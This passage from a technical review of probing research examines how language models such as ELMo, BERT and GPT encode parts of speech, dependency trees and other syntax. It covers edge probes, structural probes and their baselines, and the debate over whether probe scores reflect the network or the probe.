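The weights $a_i$ come from a small attention module, which learns which words in a span matter most. Finally, a two-layer MLP reads both span vectors and gives every possible label its own probability:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{MLP}([r_{s_1};\, r_{s_2}])\big).$$

For a part-of-speech tag, the only span is a single word. Since the probe receives nothing from outside the spans, any information about the rest of the sentence must come from the network's activations. The experimenter supplies the correct spans, so the score measures how well the probe labels known phrases and relations, not how well it finds them.

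Tenney and colleagues compared each network with a baseline in which the same kind of probe read only the network's context-free word vectors. The table gives F1 scores calculated over all label decisions together, and its last column gives the share of the baseline's error that BERT-large's layers removed.

| Task | ELMo, words only | ELMo, full | BERT-large, words only | BERT-large, full | Error removed |
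|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Phrase type | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependency type (e.g. subject) | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| Named-entity type | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Core semantic roles (e.g. doer) | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 | 77% |
| Other semantic roles (e.g. purpose) | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 | 43% |
| Coreference (same person or thing?) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
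| Proto-roles (e.g. was the doer aware?) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Relation between two things (e.g. cause) | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |

ELMo's layers added about 14 points on dependency types and 19 on core semantic roles, which are closely tied to syntax, but only about 5 on proto-roles. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the models encode syntax more than higher-level semantics. The part-of-speech gain looks small because the word alone usually determines the tag.

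The conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT-large, whose gain on coreference (15.7 points) was slightly larger than on dependency types (15.2). ELMo's 22-point gain on relation classification also looks like an exception, but a probe also given an unordered list of the sentence's words achieved more than 70% of that gain, since a word such as "caused" often indicates the relation.

The suite also included CoVe, a translation encoder trained on English and German. ELMo beat it by 6.3 points on average, but the two networks differ in training data and design as well as training task.

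Two further baselines tested what ELMo's layers contribute. The first replaced all the weights above the word vectors with random ones. It beat the words-only probe, but ELMo's learned weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement over that probe. The second let the probe look at two words on each side of every word in a span, without ELMo's LSTMs. It closed 79% of the average gap between the words-only probe and full ELMo, and all of the gap for phrase types, so much of the context in ELMo's vectors is very local. Full ELMo did better than this baseline on distant pairs. Its F1 on dependency types was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words.

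For BERT and GPT, probes did better with a learned mixture of all layers than with the top layer joined to the word vectors. On labeling phrase types, BERT-large scored 87.0 with the mixture and 80.1 with the top layer, so its lower layers must hold useful information that is harder to extract from the top layer.

### Linear probes on single layers

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer of six networks for each of seventeen tasks. Two of the tasks concern syntactic dependencies. In arc prediction, the probe receives two words and predicts whether the second depends directly on the first. Half of the pairs are real dependencies, and the other half replace the correct head with a random word from the sentence. In arc classification, every pair is a real dependency, and the probe predicts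 the type of relation.

For both tasks, the probe reads

$$[\,h_a;\; h_b;\; h_a \odot h_b\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Without this product, the probe's score for a pair would be one number for the first word plus another for the second. It could learn that verbs often have dependents, but not whether these two words belong together.

The table shows every fourth layer of BERT-large and a baseline of GloVe vectors, which are fixed for each word. The great-grandparent labels are the kind Chang and Rafferty used.

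| Layer | Part of speech | Dependency arc | Dependency type | Great-grandparent | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 90.5 | 74.1 | 77.5 | 41.2 | 73.0 |
| 0 (input) | 89.8 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 46.2 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 91.4 | 56.2 | 73.0 |
| 8 | 96.4 | 85.4 | 94.2 | 61.9 | 75.9 |
| 12 | 96.5 | 86.8 | 95.0 | 64.5 | 75.1 |
| 16 | 96.7 | 89.4 | 96.2 | 67.9 | 75.2 |
| 20 | 96.1 | 88.2 | 95.1 | 64.9 | 80.9 |
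| 24 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 58.0 | 79.4 |

The part-of-speech score is within about a point of its best by layer 4. The score for dependency arcs rises more slowly and peaks around layers 16 and 17. All four syntactic scores then fall towards the top of the network, where part of speech is only two points above GloVe. On coreference, by contrast, the linear probe barely beats GloVe until the last third of the network.

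In the LSTM versions of ELMo, the first layer above the word vectors was best for both parts of speech and dependencies. In the transformers, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle.

Liu and colleagues suspected that upper layers specialise in the network's training task at the expense of other information. To test this on ELMo, they trained new output classifiers to predict the neighbouring words from each layer. In the LSTM versions, higher layers generally predicted words better and did worse on the probing tasks. In a transformer version, the top layer was also best at predicting words, but prediction did not improve steadily across the layers below it. Their hypothesis therefore fits LSTMs better than transformers.

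They also trained the same two-layer ELMo architecture on twelve tasks, using the same small set of newspaper text. Language modelling gave the best average probing scores, although training on a related syntactic task worked better for some individual tasks, such as dependency types. The amount of text mattered more than the choice of task. After language modelling, the first LSTM layer averaged 65.9 with the small set and 79.1 with a much larger one. Without training, it averaged only 39.3, below its own input layer at 52.1. Random layers had looked much stronger in Conneau and colleagues' experiment, where the layers received pretrained word vectors.

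Liu and colleagues tested whether low scores came from missing information or from a weak probe by replacing the linear probe on ELMo with either an MLP or a small LSTM followed by a linear layer. The two had nearly the same number of parameters, but only the LSTM could use information from other words. For detecting grammatical errors, the MLP scored 47.5 and the LSTM 48.9, against 29.4 for the linear probe, so extra capacity was enough. For predicting great-grandparent labels, the linear probe scored 67.5, the MLP 78.8 and the LSTM 85.0. ELMo's vector for a single word evidently lacks some information about the word's place in a large structure, which the LSTM could gather from neighbouring vectors.

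### The claim that BERT follows a pipeline

Many older language-processing systems tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, identified names, assigned semantic roles and finally worked out which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, claimed that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order. They applied edge probing to BERT and measured each task's position in two ways.

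The first measure comes from a probe that reads a mixture of all the layers. For task $\tau$ and word $i$, its input is

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)},$$

where $\gamma_\tau$ is a learned overall scale and the mixing weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to one. Training sets these weights along with the rest of the probe. Their centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$, is the average layer from which the probe draws.

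The second measure uses a series of probes. Probe 0 reads only the word vectors, probe 1 also reads layer 1, and so on up the network. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

and the "expected layer" is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}.$$

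Suppose probes on a three-layer network score 80, 90, 94 and 95 as they gain access to layers 0 to 3 in turn. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is $(10 + 8 + 3)/15 = 1.4$. If the full probe gives the layers weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the centre of gravity is 2.0. The expected layer is lower because probes can already classify most examples correctly from the early layers, even though a probe with access to all the layers relies more on the later ones.

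In BERT-large, the largest gains mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. On both measures, they reported that parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order at similar relative depths. Relations and proto-roles had no clear position in BERT-large because their mixing weights were almost uniform and their gains were spread across nearly all layers.

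The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying its semantic role as the thing "smoked", although semantic roles are supposed to come later in the pipeline than entity labels.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and in multilingual BERT. But the mixing weights rose and fell several times across the layers, so no single layer contained all the useful information for a task.

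### Is the order real?

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) shows that failing to control for context length can lead to contradictory conclusions about where a network performs each task. Context length is the length of the shortest stretch of text that must be processed to make a prediction. If one task's dataset contains mostly short-context examples and another's mostly long-context ones, an apparent difference between the tasks may come from the lengths.

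Some invented numbers show how the order can even reverse. Suppose short-context examples of task A become solvable at layer 3 and long ones at layer 9, while for task B the layers are 2 and 8. Task A comes later at either length. If 90% of A's examples are short but only 20% of B's are, the averages are

$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 9 = 3.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8,$$

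and A seems to come much earlier.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) raised a different, statistical objection. They calculated how well each measure from the pipeline paper correlated with the proposed order of the eight tasks. The correlation was very strong for the expected layer ($r = 0.933$), but for the centre of gravity it was weak and could easily be due to chance ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$).

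Niu and colleagues also argued that the expected layer confuses how deep information sits with how widely it is spread. For six of the eight tasks, the largest gain came from the first layer, and for the other two it came within the first four. If a task makes 60% of its gain at layer 1 and the remaining 40% evenly across all 24 layers, its expected layer is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 12.5 = 5.6$, although layer 1 contributes by far the most. A task with equal gains at every layer has an expected layer of 12.5, although layer 12 or 13 contributes no more than any other. On this reading, BERT could hold surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel throughout its layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread. They judged the pipeline claim inconclusive because the published results fit this account equally well.

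Niu and colleagues also challenged a 2019 paper by Jawahar and colleagues, which had placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. In the 2019 experiments, which used Conneau and colleagues' ten sentence tasks, all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones scored highest between layers 6 and 9. Niu and colleagues measured how well the order of the best layers matched the proposed order using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect match between two rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Their own probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for layers and word positions in every sentence, gave much the same result, with values of 0.503 and 0.134.

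These are strong reasons to doubt a general progression from syntax to semantics, but the narrower claim that parts of speech come before dependencies has better support. Liu and colleagues' published layer scores allow a separate check, because their linear probes read one layer at a time, without mixing weights or expected layers. The table gives the highest-scoring layer for each task, using newspaper text for the three syntactic tasks.

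| Network (layers) | Part of speech | Dependency arc | Dependency type | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, LSTM (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ELMo, transformer (6) | 1 | 3 | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| GPT (12) | 4 and 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| BERT-base (12) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| BERT-large (24) | 13 and 14 | 17 | 16 | 21 |

In all four transformers, part of speech peaks at an earlier layer than either dependency task. Coreference peaks last in the two BERT models but before the dependency tasks in GPT, so the pipeline order may be partly specific to BERT.

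Even the layer gap between parts of speech and dependencies rests on small differences in score. BERT-base scores 96.95% on part of speech at layer 6 and 96.68% at layer 9, and on a second dataset of web text, its part-of-speech and arc scores both peak at layer 8. The probes also don't control for context length. Part-of-speech tags usually require less context than dependencies, so the remaining gap might reflect only how far information has travelled between words by each layer.

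Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, examined BERT's predictions for masked words at each layer instead of training probes. They reproduced the broad layer pattern from the probing studies, so probe training alone is unlikely to explain it. They also found that the layers at which syntactic and semantic information appeared varied by word category, which an average over all words would hide.

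### Does the pattern hold in current models?

Many reviews say that language models hold much of their syntactic information in the middle layers, but the evidence comes disproportionately from BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformer language models, up to July 2025, and BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results. The review found almost no studies that used only probes on models that predict text from left to right, as most current large language models do, although some studies of these models combined probes with interventions.

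Of the networks in the last table, GPT was trained most like these models. Its best layers for parts of speech are about 40% of the way up, and its best layers for dependencies are about 70% of the way up. GPT is one small model from 2018, so its figures are a poor basis for choosing a layer in a current model.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether syntactic probe scores predict a model's behaviour. It compared probing results for 32 open-weight transformers with their performance on targeted syntax tests, which typically check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Across a range of English constructions, the probing results failed to predict performance on these tests. The layer with the highest dependency score is therefore not necessarily the one that matters most for a model's grammar.

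A single score for "syntax" also hides differences between relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that probes recover some dependency relations better than others and that their performance varies with the distance between the two words. Relations with similar grammatical properties showed similar patterns. Two layers or models can therefore have different average scores because they handle different relations or distances well, even if neither is better at syntax overall.

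## Can a whole dependency tree be read from word vectors?

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to its head, the word it depends on, except for the root, which has no head and is usually the main verb. In "the cat chased mice", "chased" is the root, "cat" and "mice" depend on it, and "the" depends on "cat". A sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ of these links, or edges, which connect all the words without forming a loop.

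A probe that classifies one pair of words at a time can do well without finding a tree. Suppose that in "the cat chased mice" it links "the" with "cat", "cat" with "chased" and "the" with "chased". It classifies four of the six pairs correctly, but its links form a loop and leave out "mice". In a 20-word sentence, only 19 of the 190 pairs are edges, so a probe that always predicts "no edge" is right 90% of the time. Edge probing gives the probe the correct pairs, so it cannot test for a tree either. The decoder that Shi and colleagues retrained wrote out whole trees, but it was large enough to learn much of English grammar by itself.

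### Turning a tree into distances

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a small probe that outputs a whole tree. The probe is based on the tree distance $d_T(w_i, w_j)$, the number of edges on the path between two words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from the post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four edges away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one edge away. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction of its edges, because two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1.

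Activations also have distances between them, but a word's vector holds much besides syntax, so Hewitt and Manning did not expect the raw distances to match the tree. Their structural probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps each activation $h_i$ to a new point $Bh_i$, and it measures squared distances between the new points:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

If activations have $m$ entries and $B$ has $k$ rows, the new points have $k$ coordinates. Training looks for the one matrix that best reproduces the tree distances in all the training sentences:

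$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \,\Big|.$$

The inner sum covers every pair of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by the squared sentence length $|s|^2$ stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

To get a tree for a new sentence, the experimenter computes the predicted distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest, linking each pair unless the link would close a loop.

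Distances are the same in both directions, so they cannot show which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a separate depth probe, which learns another matrix $B$ such that the squared length $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$ approximates the number of edges between word $i$ and the root. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root, and of any two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent.

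### Why the distance is squared

Suppose that the probe maps the words of "the cat chased mice" to these points:

$$\text{the}=(1,0,0),\quad \text{cat}=(0,0,0),\quad \text{chased}=(0,1,0),\quad \text{mice}=(0,1,1).$$

| Pair | Edges between them | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the – cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat – chased | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chased – mice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the – chased | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
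| cat – mice | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| the – mice | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |

The squared distances equal the tree distances for all six pairs because each edge is a step of length one, perpendicular to the other steps. Going from "the" to "mice" takes three such steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is $1+1+1=3$. The minimum spanning tree consists of the three pairs at distance 1, which are the correct edges.

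Plain distances could also fit this sentence, because its tree is a chain and the words could sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Plain distances fail once a word has three neighbours, as "chased" does in "the cat often chased mice". "Cat" and "mice" must be 2 apart and each 1 away from "chased", so "chased" has to lie halfway between them. By the same reasoning, "chased" lies halfway between "cat" and "often". Then "mice" and "often" fall on the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Squared distances still work, because a fourth coordinate can give "often" its own direction. At $(0,1,0,1)$, its squared distance is 1 from "chased", 2 from "cat" and "mice", and 3 from "the".

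Hewitt and Manning had found by experiment that squaring the distance worked better, but they left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They proved that any tree of $n$ words can be represented exactly in $n-1$ dimensions by making each edge a step perpendicular to all the others, and that for any power of the distance below 2, some trees have no exact representation. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so a network could get approximately the right distances by placing each word one random step from its head, without computing a layout for the whole sentence.

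Squaring the distances affects how well the probe trains, but once the probe has predicted them, it doesn't affect which tree they give. Taking square roots keeps the word pairs in the same order from closest to farthest, so the minimum spanning tree stays the same.

The example also shows why depth needs its own matrix. The four points have squared lengths of 1, 0, 1 and 2, so using these as depths would make "cat" the root. The squared distances from "chased" are 2, 1, 0 and 1, which are the correct depths. But the root's position varies between sentences, and a fixed matrix cannot subtract a different point each time.

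Real activations fit this pattern only roughly. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to BERT-large and averaged the squared edge length for each type of dependency. An exact fit would give 1 for every type, but the averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 and differed systematically between types.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences whose hand-made trees they converted to dependencies. Their main score was the undirected attachment score, the percentage of edges in the correct tree that also appear in the predicted tree, ignoring punctuation. They also measured the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 if the probe puts the distances in the right order. For the depth probe, they reported how often it found the root and how well it ranked the words by depth.

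| What the probe reads | Edges correct (%) | Distance correlation | Root correct (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (link each word to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of nearby word vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random bidirectional LSTM on the word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
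| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

Almost half of all edges join neighbouring words, so a chain linking each word to the next is a strong baseline. The context-free word vectors score far below it because they contain no information about position. The random LSTM beats the chain by 11 points, but its trees mostly differ from the chain in simple ways. ELMo's first layer, which has the same size and is built on the same word vectors, scores 17 points higher than the random LSTM because it is trained.

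The poor results on context-free vectors also suggest that the probe cannot learn to parse by itself from whatever it receives. (The general dispute about how much a probe can learn on its own is the subject of the next section.)

These scores are too low to justify the word "entire" in Hewitt and Manning's conclusion that the networks' vector geometry implicitly contains entire syntax trees. With a score of 82.5%, the probe gets an average of three or four of the 19 edges wrong in a 20-word sentence. The post about the probe mentions trees in which "the" depends directly on a verb, a mistake no ordinary parser would make.

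Limiting the number of rows in $B$ showed how many dimensions the probe needs. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 to 128 rows, although activations have 768 entries in BERT-base and 1,024 in the other two networks. Hewitt and Manning did not explain why all three networks needed about the same number. Part of the reason may be that an exact tree for a 20-word sentence occupies only 19 dimensions, so 64 leave ample room for most sentences in any of the networks. The number may therefore reflect sentence length as much as how the networks store syntax.

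### A probe or a parser?

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked why anyone should design a special method for this task when parsing research already had suitable ones. They compared the structural probe with a simple parser that has the same matrix $B$ and the same distance function, and differs only in its training objective. For a sentence with correct tree $t$ and predicted distances $D_{ij}$, the parser minimises

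$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} D_{ij} \;-\; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j)\in t'} D_{ij},$$

where $t'$ ranges over all possible trees for the sentence. The difference is zero when no other tree has a smaller total distance than the correct one. This objective does not require the distances themselves to be right. In the cat example, a distance of 1 for each of the three edges and 2 for every other pair would satisfy it perfectly, even though "the" would then be as close to "mice" as to "chased".

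Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both methods on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser found more correct edges in seven of them, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. They then turned each method's distances into a tree and recalculated the distances from that tree. This reduced the gap in correlation to an average of 0.0006, with the parser ahead. They tentatively recommended the attachment score, which parsing researchers already understood, and argued that anyone proposing a new measure should show why it matters.

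A reviewer objected that the parser is trained with the tree constraint built in, so it cannot show whether the trees were there "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances. The reply is fair, but the two methods still test different claims. Hewitt and Manning had written that a more complex probe would almost certainly parse better, and that theirs tests the strict hypothesis that distances between all pairs of words match the tree. The parser's results do not refute this hypothesis, but they show that the structural probe's attachment score underestimates how many edges a linear map can recover, so the score is a poor measure of how much syntax a network encodes.

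### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe might also find edges from the meanings of words rather than from syntax. "Cat", "chased" and "mice" fit together in one obvious way, and a probe could learn from ordinary text that animals tend to be linked to verbs of chasing. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took the test sentences of an English treebank (a collection of sentences with hand-checked trees) and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that could plausibly be English. Each invented word had the right ending for its grammatical role, so the correct tree stayed the same.

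They trained the structural probe and the parser-style probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. All the scores were lower on the nonsense sentences, and the attachment score with the parser-style probe dropped by 15.4 points on average. All three networks still beat every baseline, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than context-free word vectors with position information.

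The structural probe's distance correlations look much worse. One baseline ignores the words and predicts a typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the plain chain at 0.584. A high distance correlation is weak evidence of syntax, because a guess based only on sentence length came within 0.08 of BERT even on normal sentences.

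The experiment establishes that scores on ordinary text mix syntax with meaning, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the networks lack syntax. A probe trained on normal sentences can rely on word meaning, so it may not learn to detect purely syntactic information. They would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense as well, but did not have enough invented words. The networks had also seen few if any of these words in their own training, which could make their activations less reliable. BERT's remaining 20-point lead is the experiment's best evidence that some of the structure can be recovered without meaning.

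Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined whether probes do worse on words that are hard to predict from context. They found little or no effect and suggested that the probes should generalise fairly well to nonsensical sentences. But a probe can still use the meaning of an unexpected real word, so their result does not answer the earlier question.

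### Other languages

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes for eleven languages on one network and tested whether a probe works on a language it was not trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct edges for five languages and the average for all eleven. The random network keeps its trained word vectors.

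| | Arabic | German | English | Finnish | Chinese | Average (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 57.1 | 42.8 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Random layers | 49.8 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 41.1 | 52.9 |
| Probe trained on the same language | 72.8 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 76.3 | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| Probe trained on the ten others | 70.4 | 75.1 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 51.3 | 70.4 |

A probe trained only on other languages keeps about 70% of the improvement over the stronger baseline, so multilingual BERT must place syntactic information from different languages in overlapping parts of its activation space, although the overlap is small for Chinese. The transfer does not depend on shared word order alone, because probes trained on languages that nearly always put adjectives before the noun recovered French adjectives that follow the noun as well as those that precede it.

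Chi and colleagues also examined the difference vectors $B(h_{\text{head}} - h_{\text{dependent}})$. These form clusters that largely match linguists' categories, such as subject or adjectival modifier, and the English and French clusters coincide. The probe was trained only on distances, without category labels, so it could not have learned the categories from its training data. The clusters are therefore better evidence about the network than another high attachment score would be.

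The correct tree depends partly on the annotation scheme. In Universal Dependencies, the scheme that Chi and colleagues used, "store" is the head of "to" in "to the store", while a surface-syntactic variant makes "to" the head. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) cites a comparison in which the structural probe scored better with Universal Dependencies in most languages, for both BERT and ELMo. A probe can therefore score lower because the network's geometry follows a different convention, even if the network encodes just as much syntax.

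### Directions and labels

An undirected tree without labels leaves out much of what linguists mean by syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell calculated that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, but more than a billion once every edge has a direction and one of 36 labels. With only 125 options, it is much easier to guess the tree from common patterns.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, built DepProbe, a linear probe that recovers directed, labeled trees. It combines the distance matrix $B$ with a second matrix $L$, an ordinary linear probe that predicts each word's relation to its head, with "root" as one of the possible relations. DepProbe starts from the word most likely to be the root and repeatedly attaches the remaining word closest to any word already in the tree. Every edge points away from the root, so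 DepProbe doesn't need a depth probe to determine direction. For the cat sentence, it would start at "chased", attach "cat" and "mice" to it, and then attach "the" to "cat". The labels from $L$ would make these a subject, an object and a determiner.

Across 13 languages, DepProbe on multilingual BERT found the right head for 67% of words on average, and both the right head and the right label for 60%. An earlier probe that combined distance and depth found the right head about 3 percentage points more often but gave no labels. A full parser reached 91% for heads and 88% for heads with labels. It trained 183 million weights, including BERT's own, while DepProbe trained 127,000. Because the full parser is nonlinear and retrains the network, its lead over DepProbe does not measure how much information the original activations lack.

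Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested a polar probe from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). It still uses the distance between two words to indicate whether an edge connects them, and it uses the angle of their difference vector to represent the type and direction of the relation. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) instead extends structural probing by allowing the map to be non-linear.

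### Where the probes fail in newer models

Most of these results come from BERT and its relatives, but several recent papers have applied structural probes to later language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained 13 probes on a treebank of English web text. At the best layer of each model, the probes recovered 56% to 67% of edges, with distance correlations of 0.65 to 0.76. As in BERT, scores rose to a plateau in the middle of the network and fell somewhat towards the output. These scores are lower than BERT's in 2019, but the text and annotation scheme differ, so newer models do not necessarily encode less syntax.

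Diego-Simón and colleagues examined when the probes go wrong, using BERT-large and two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained structural and polar probes on web text and tested them on natural sentences and 80,000 artificial ones. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a gap of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that edge by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell more slowly for the polar probe.

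The probes' accuracy also fell with depth in the tree, even when the subject and verb were adjacent. For edges ten levels down in natural sentences, the trained probes did no better than distances between the raw activations. Overall, however, the probes found edges far more accurately than either those distances or a linear baseline.

In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link the verb to "cat", the nearest noun. They made this mistake more often when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. In the original post about the structural probe, BERT-large kept a singular subject close to its verb despite several nouns in between, but those nouns were all plural, and nouns that differ in number from the subject are the easier case.

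Accuracy also depends on the kind of edge. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* compared five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Accuracy was highest for fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was seen". It was among the lowest for links between two clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", where "forgot" depends on "burned". The frequency of each kind of edge in the treebank did not explain the ranking.

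Like distance, the diversity of a relation's heads predicted the probe's score, which was lower when the vectors of the possible head words varied more. We would expect this if the models represent a relation partly through the particular words in it, and not as a fully abstract link. Word order in training also mattered, since none of the patterns appeared in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words.

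*Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the structural probe to study the order in which a network assembles a tree. It combines the probe with the expected-layer measure from the work on BERT's supposed pipeline. The order in BERT was bottom-up, with small pieces of the tree becoming recoverable at earlier layers than the larger structures that contain them. Niu and colleagues' objection to the expected layer could apply to this finding too.

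## Does a high score reflect the network or the probe?

The structural probe did badly on context-free word vectors, so it evidently cannot parse by itself. Many other probes are much more flexible. A common MLP probe has over a million weights, and experiments on English part of speech often train it on about 950,000 labelled words. Hewitt and Liang warned that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

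### Untrained networks and the amount of probe data

Zhang and Bowman's full results show how much of a score can come from the probe's own training. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, trained on all the labelled sentences, a tenth of them, or a hundredth (about 400). The three trained networks learned from the same 5 million sentences, and the LSTM rows are for the first layer.

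| What the probe reads | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word (no activations) | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Random word vectors | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Auto-encoder | 91.8 | 89.0 | 79.5 |
| Translation encoder | 95.9 | 94.8 | 92.9 |
| Bidirectional language model | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

The random word vectors contain nothing about grammar, since each word has its own arbitrary list of numbers. The probe still tags 90.2% of words correctly because it learns from the labels which vector goes with which tag. Looking up each word's usual tag gives about the same score.

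The untrained LSTM mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. This helps a probe that has enough data to memorise combinations of words, but a probe trained on 400 sentences does worse on the mixed vectors than on the plain random ones. The same cut in training data lowers the probe's score on the language model's vectors by only about two points.

Training the network therefore seems to add 2.5 points when the probe gets all of its training data and 19.5 points when it gets 1%. The experiment gives no reason to prefer one amount of data over the other.

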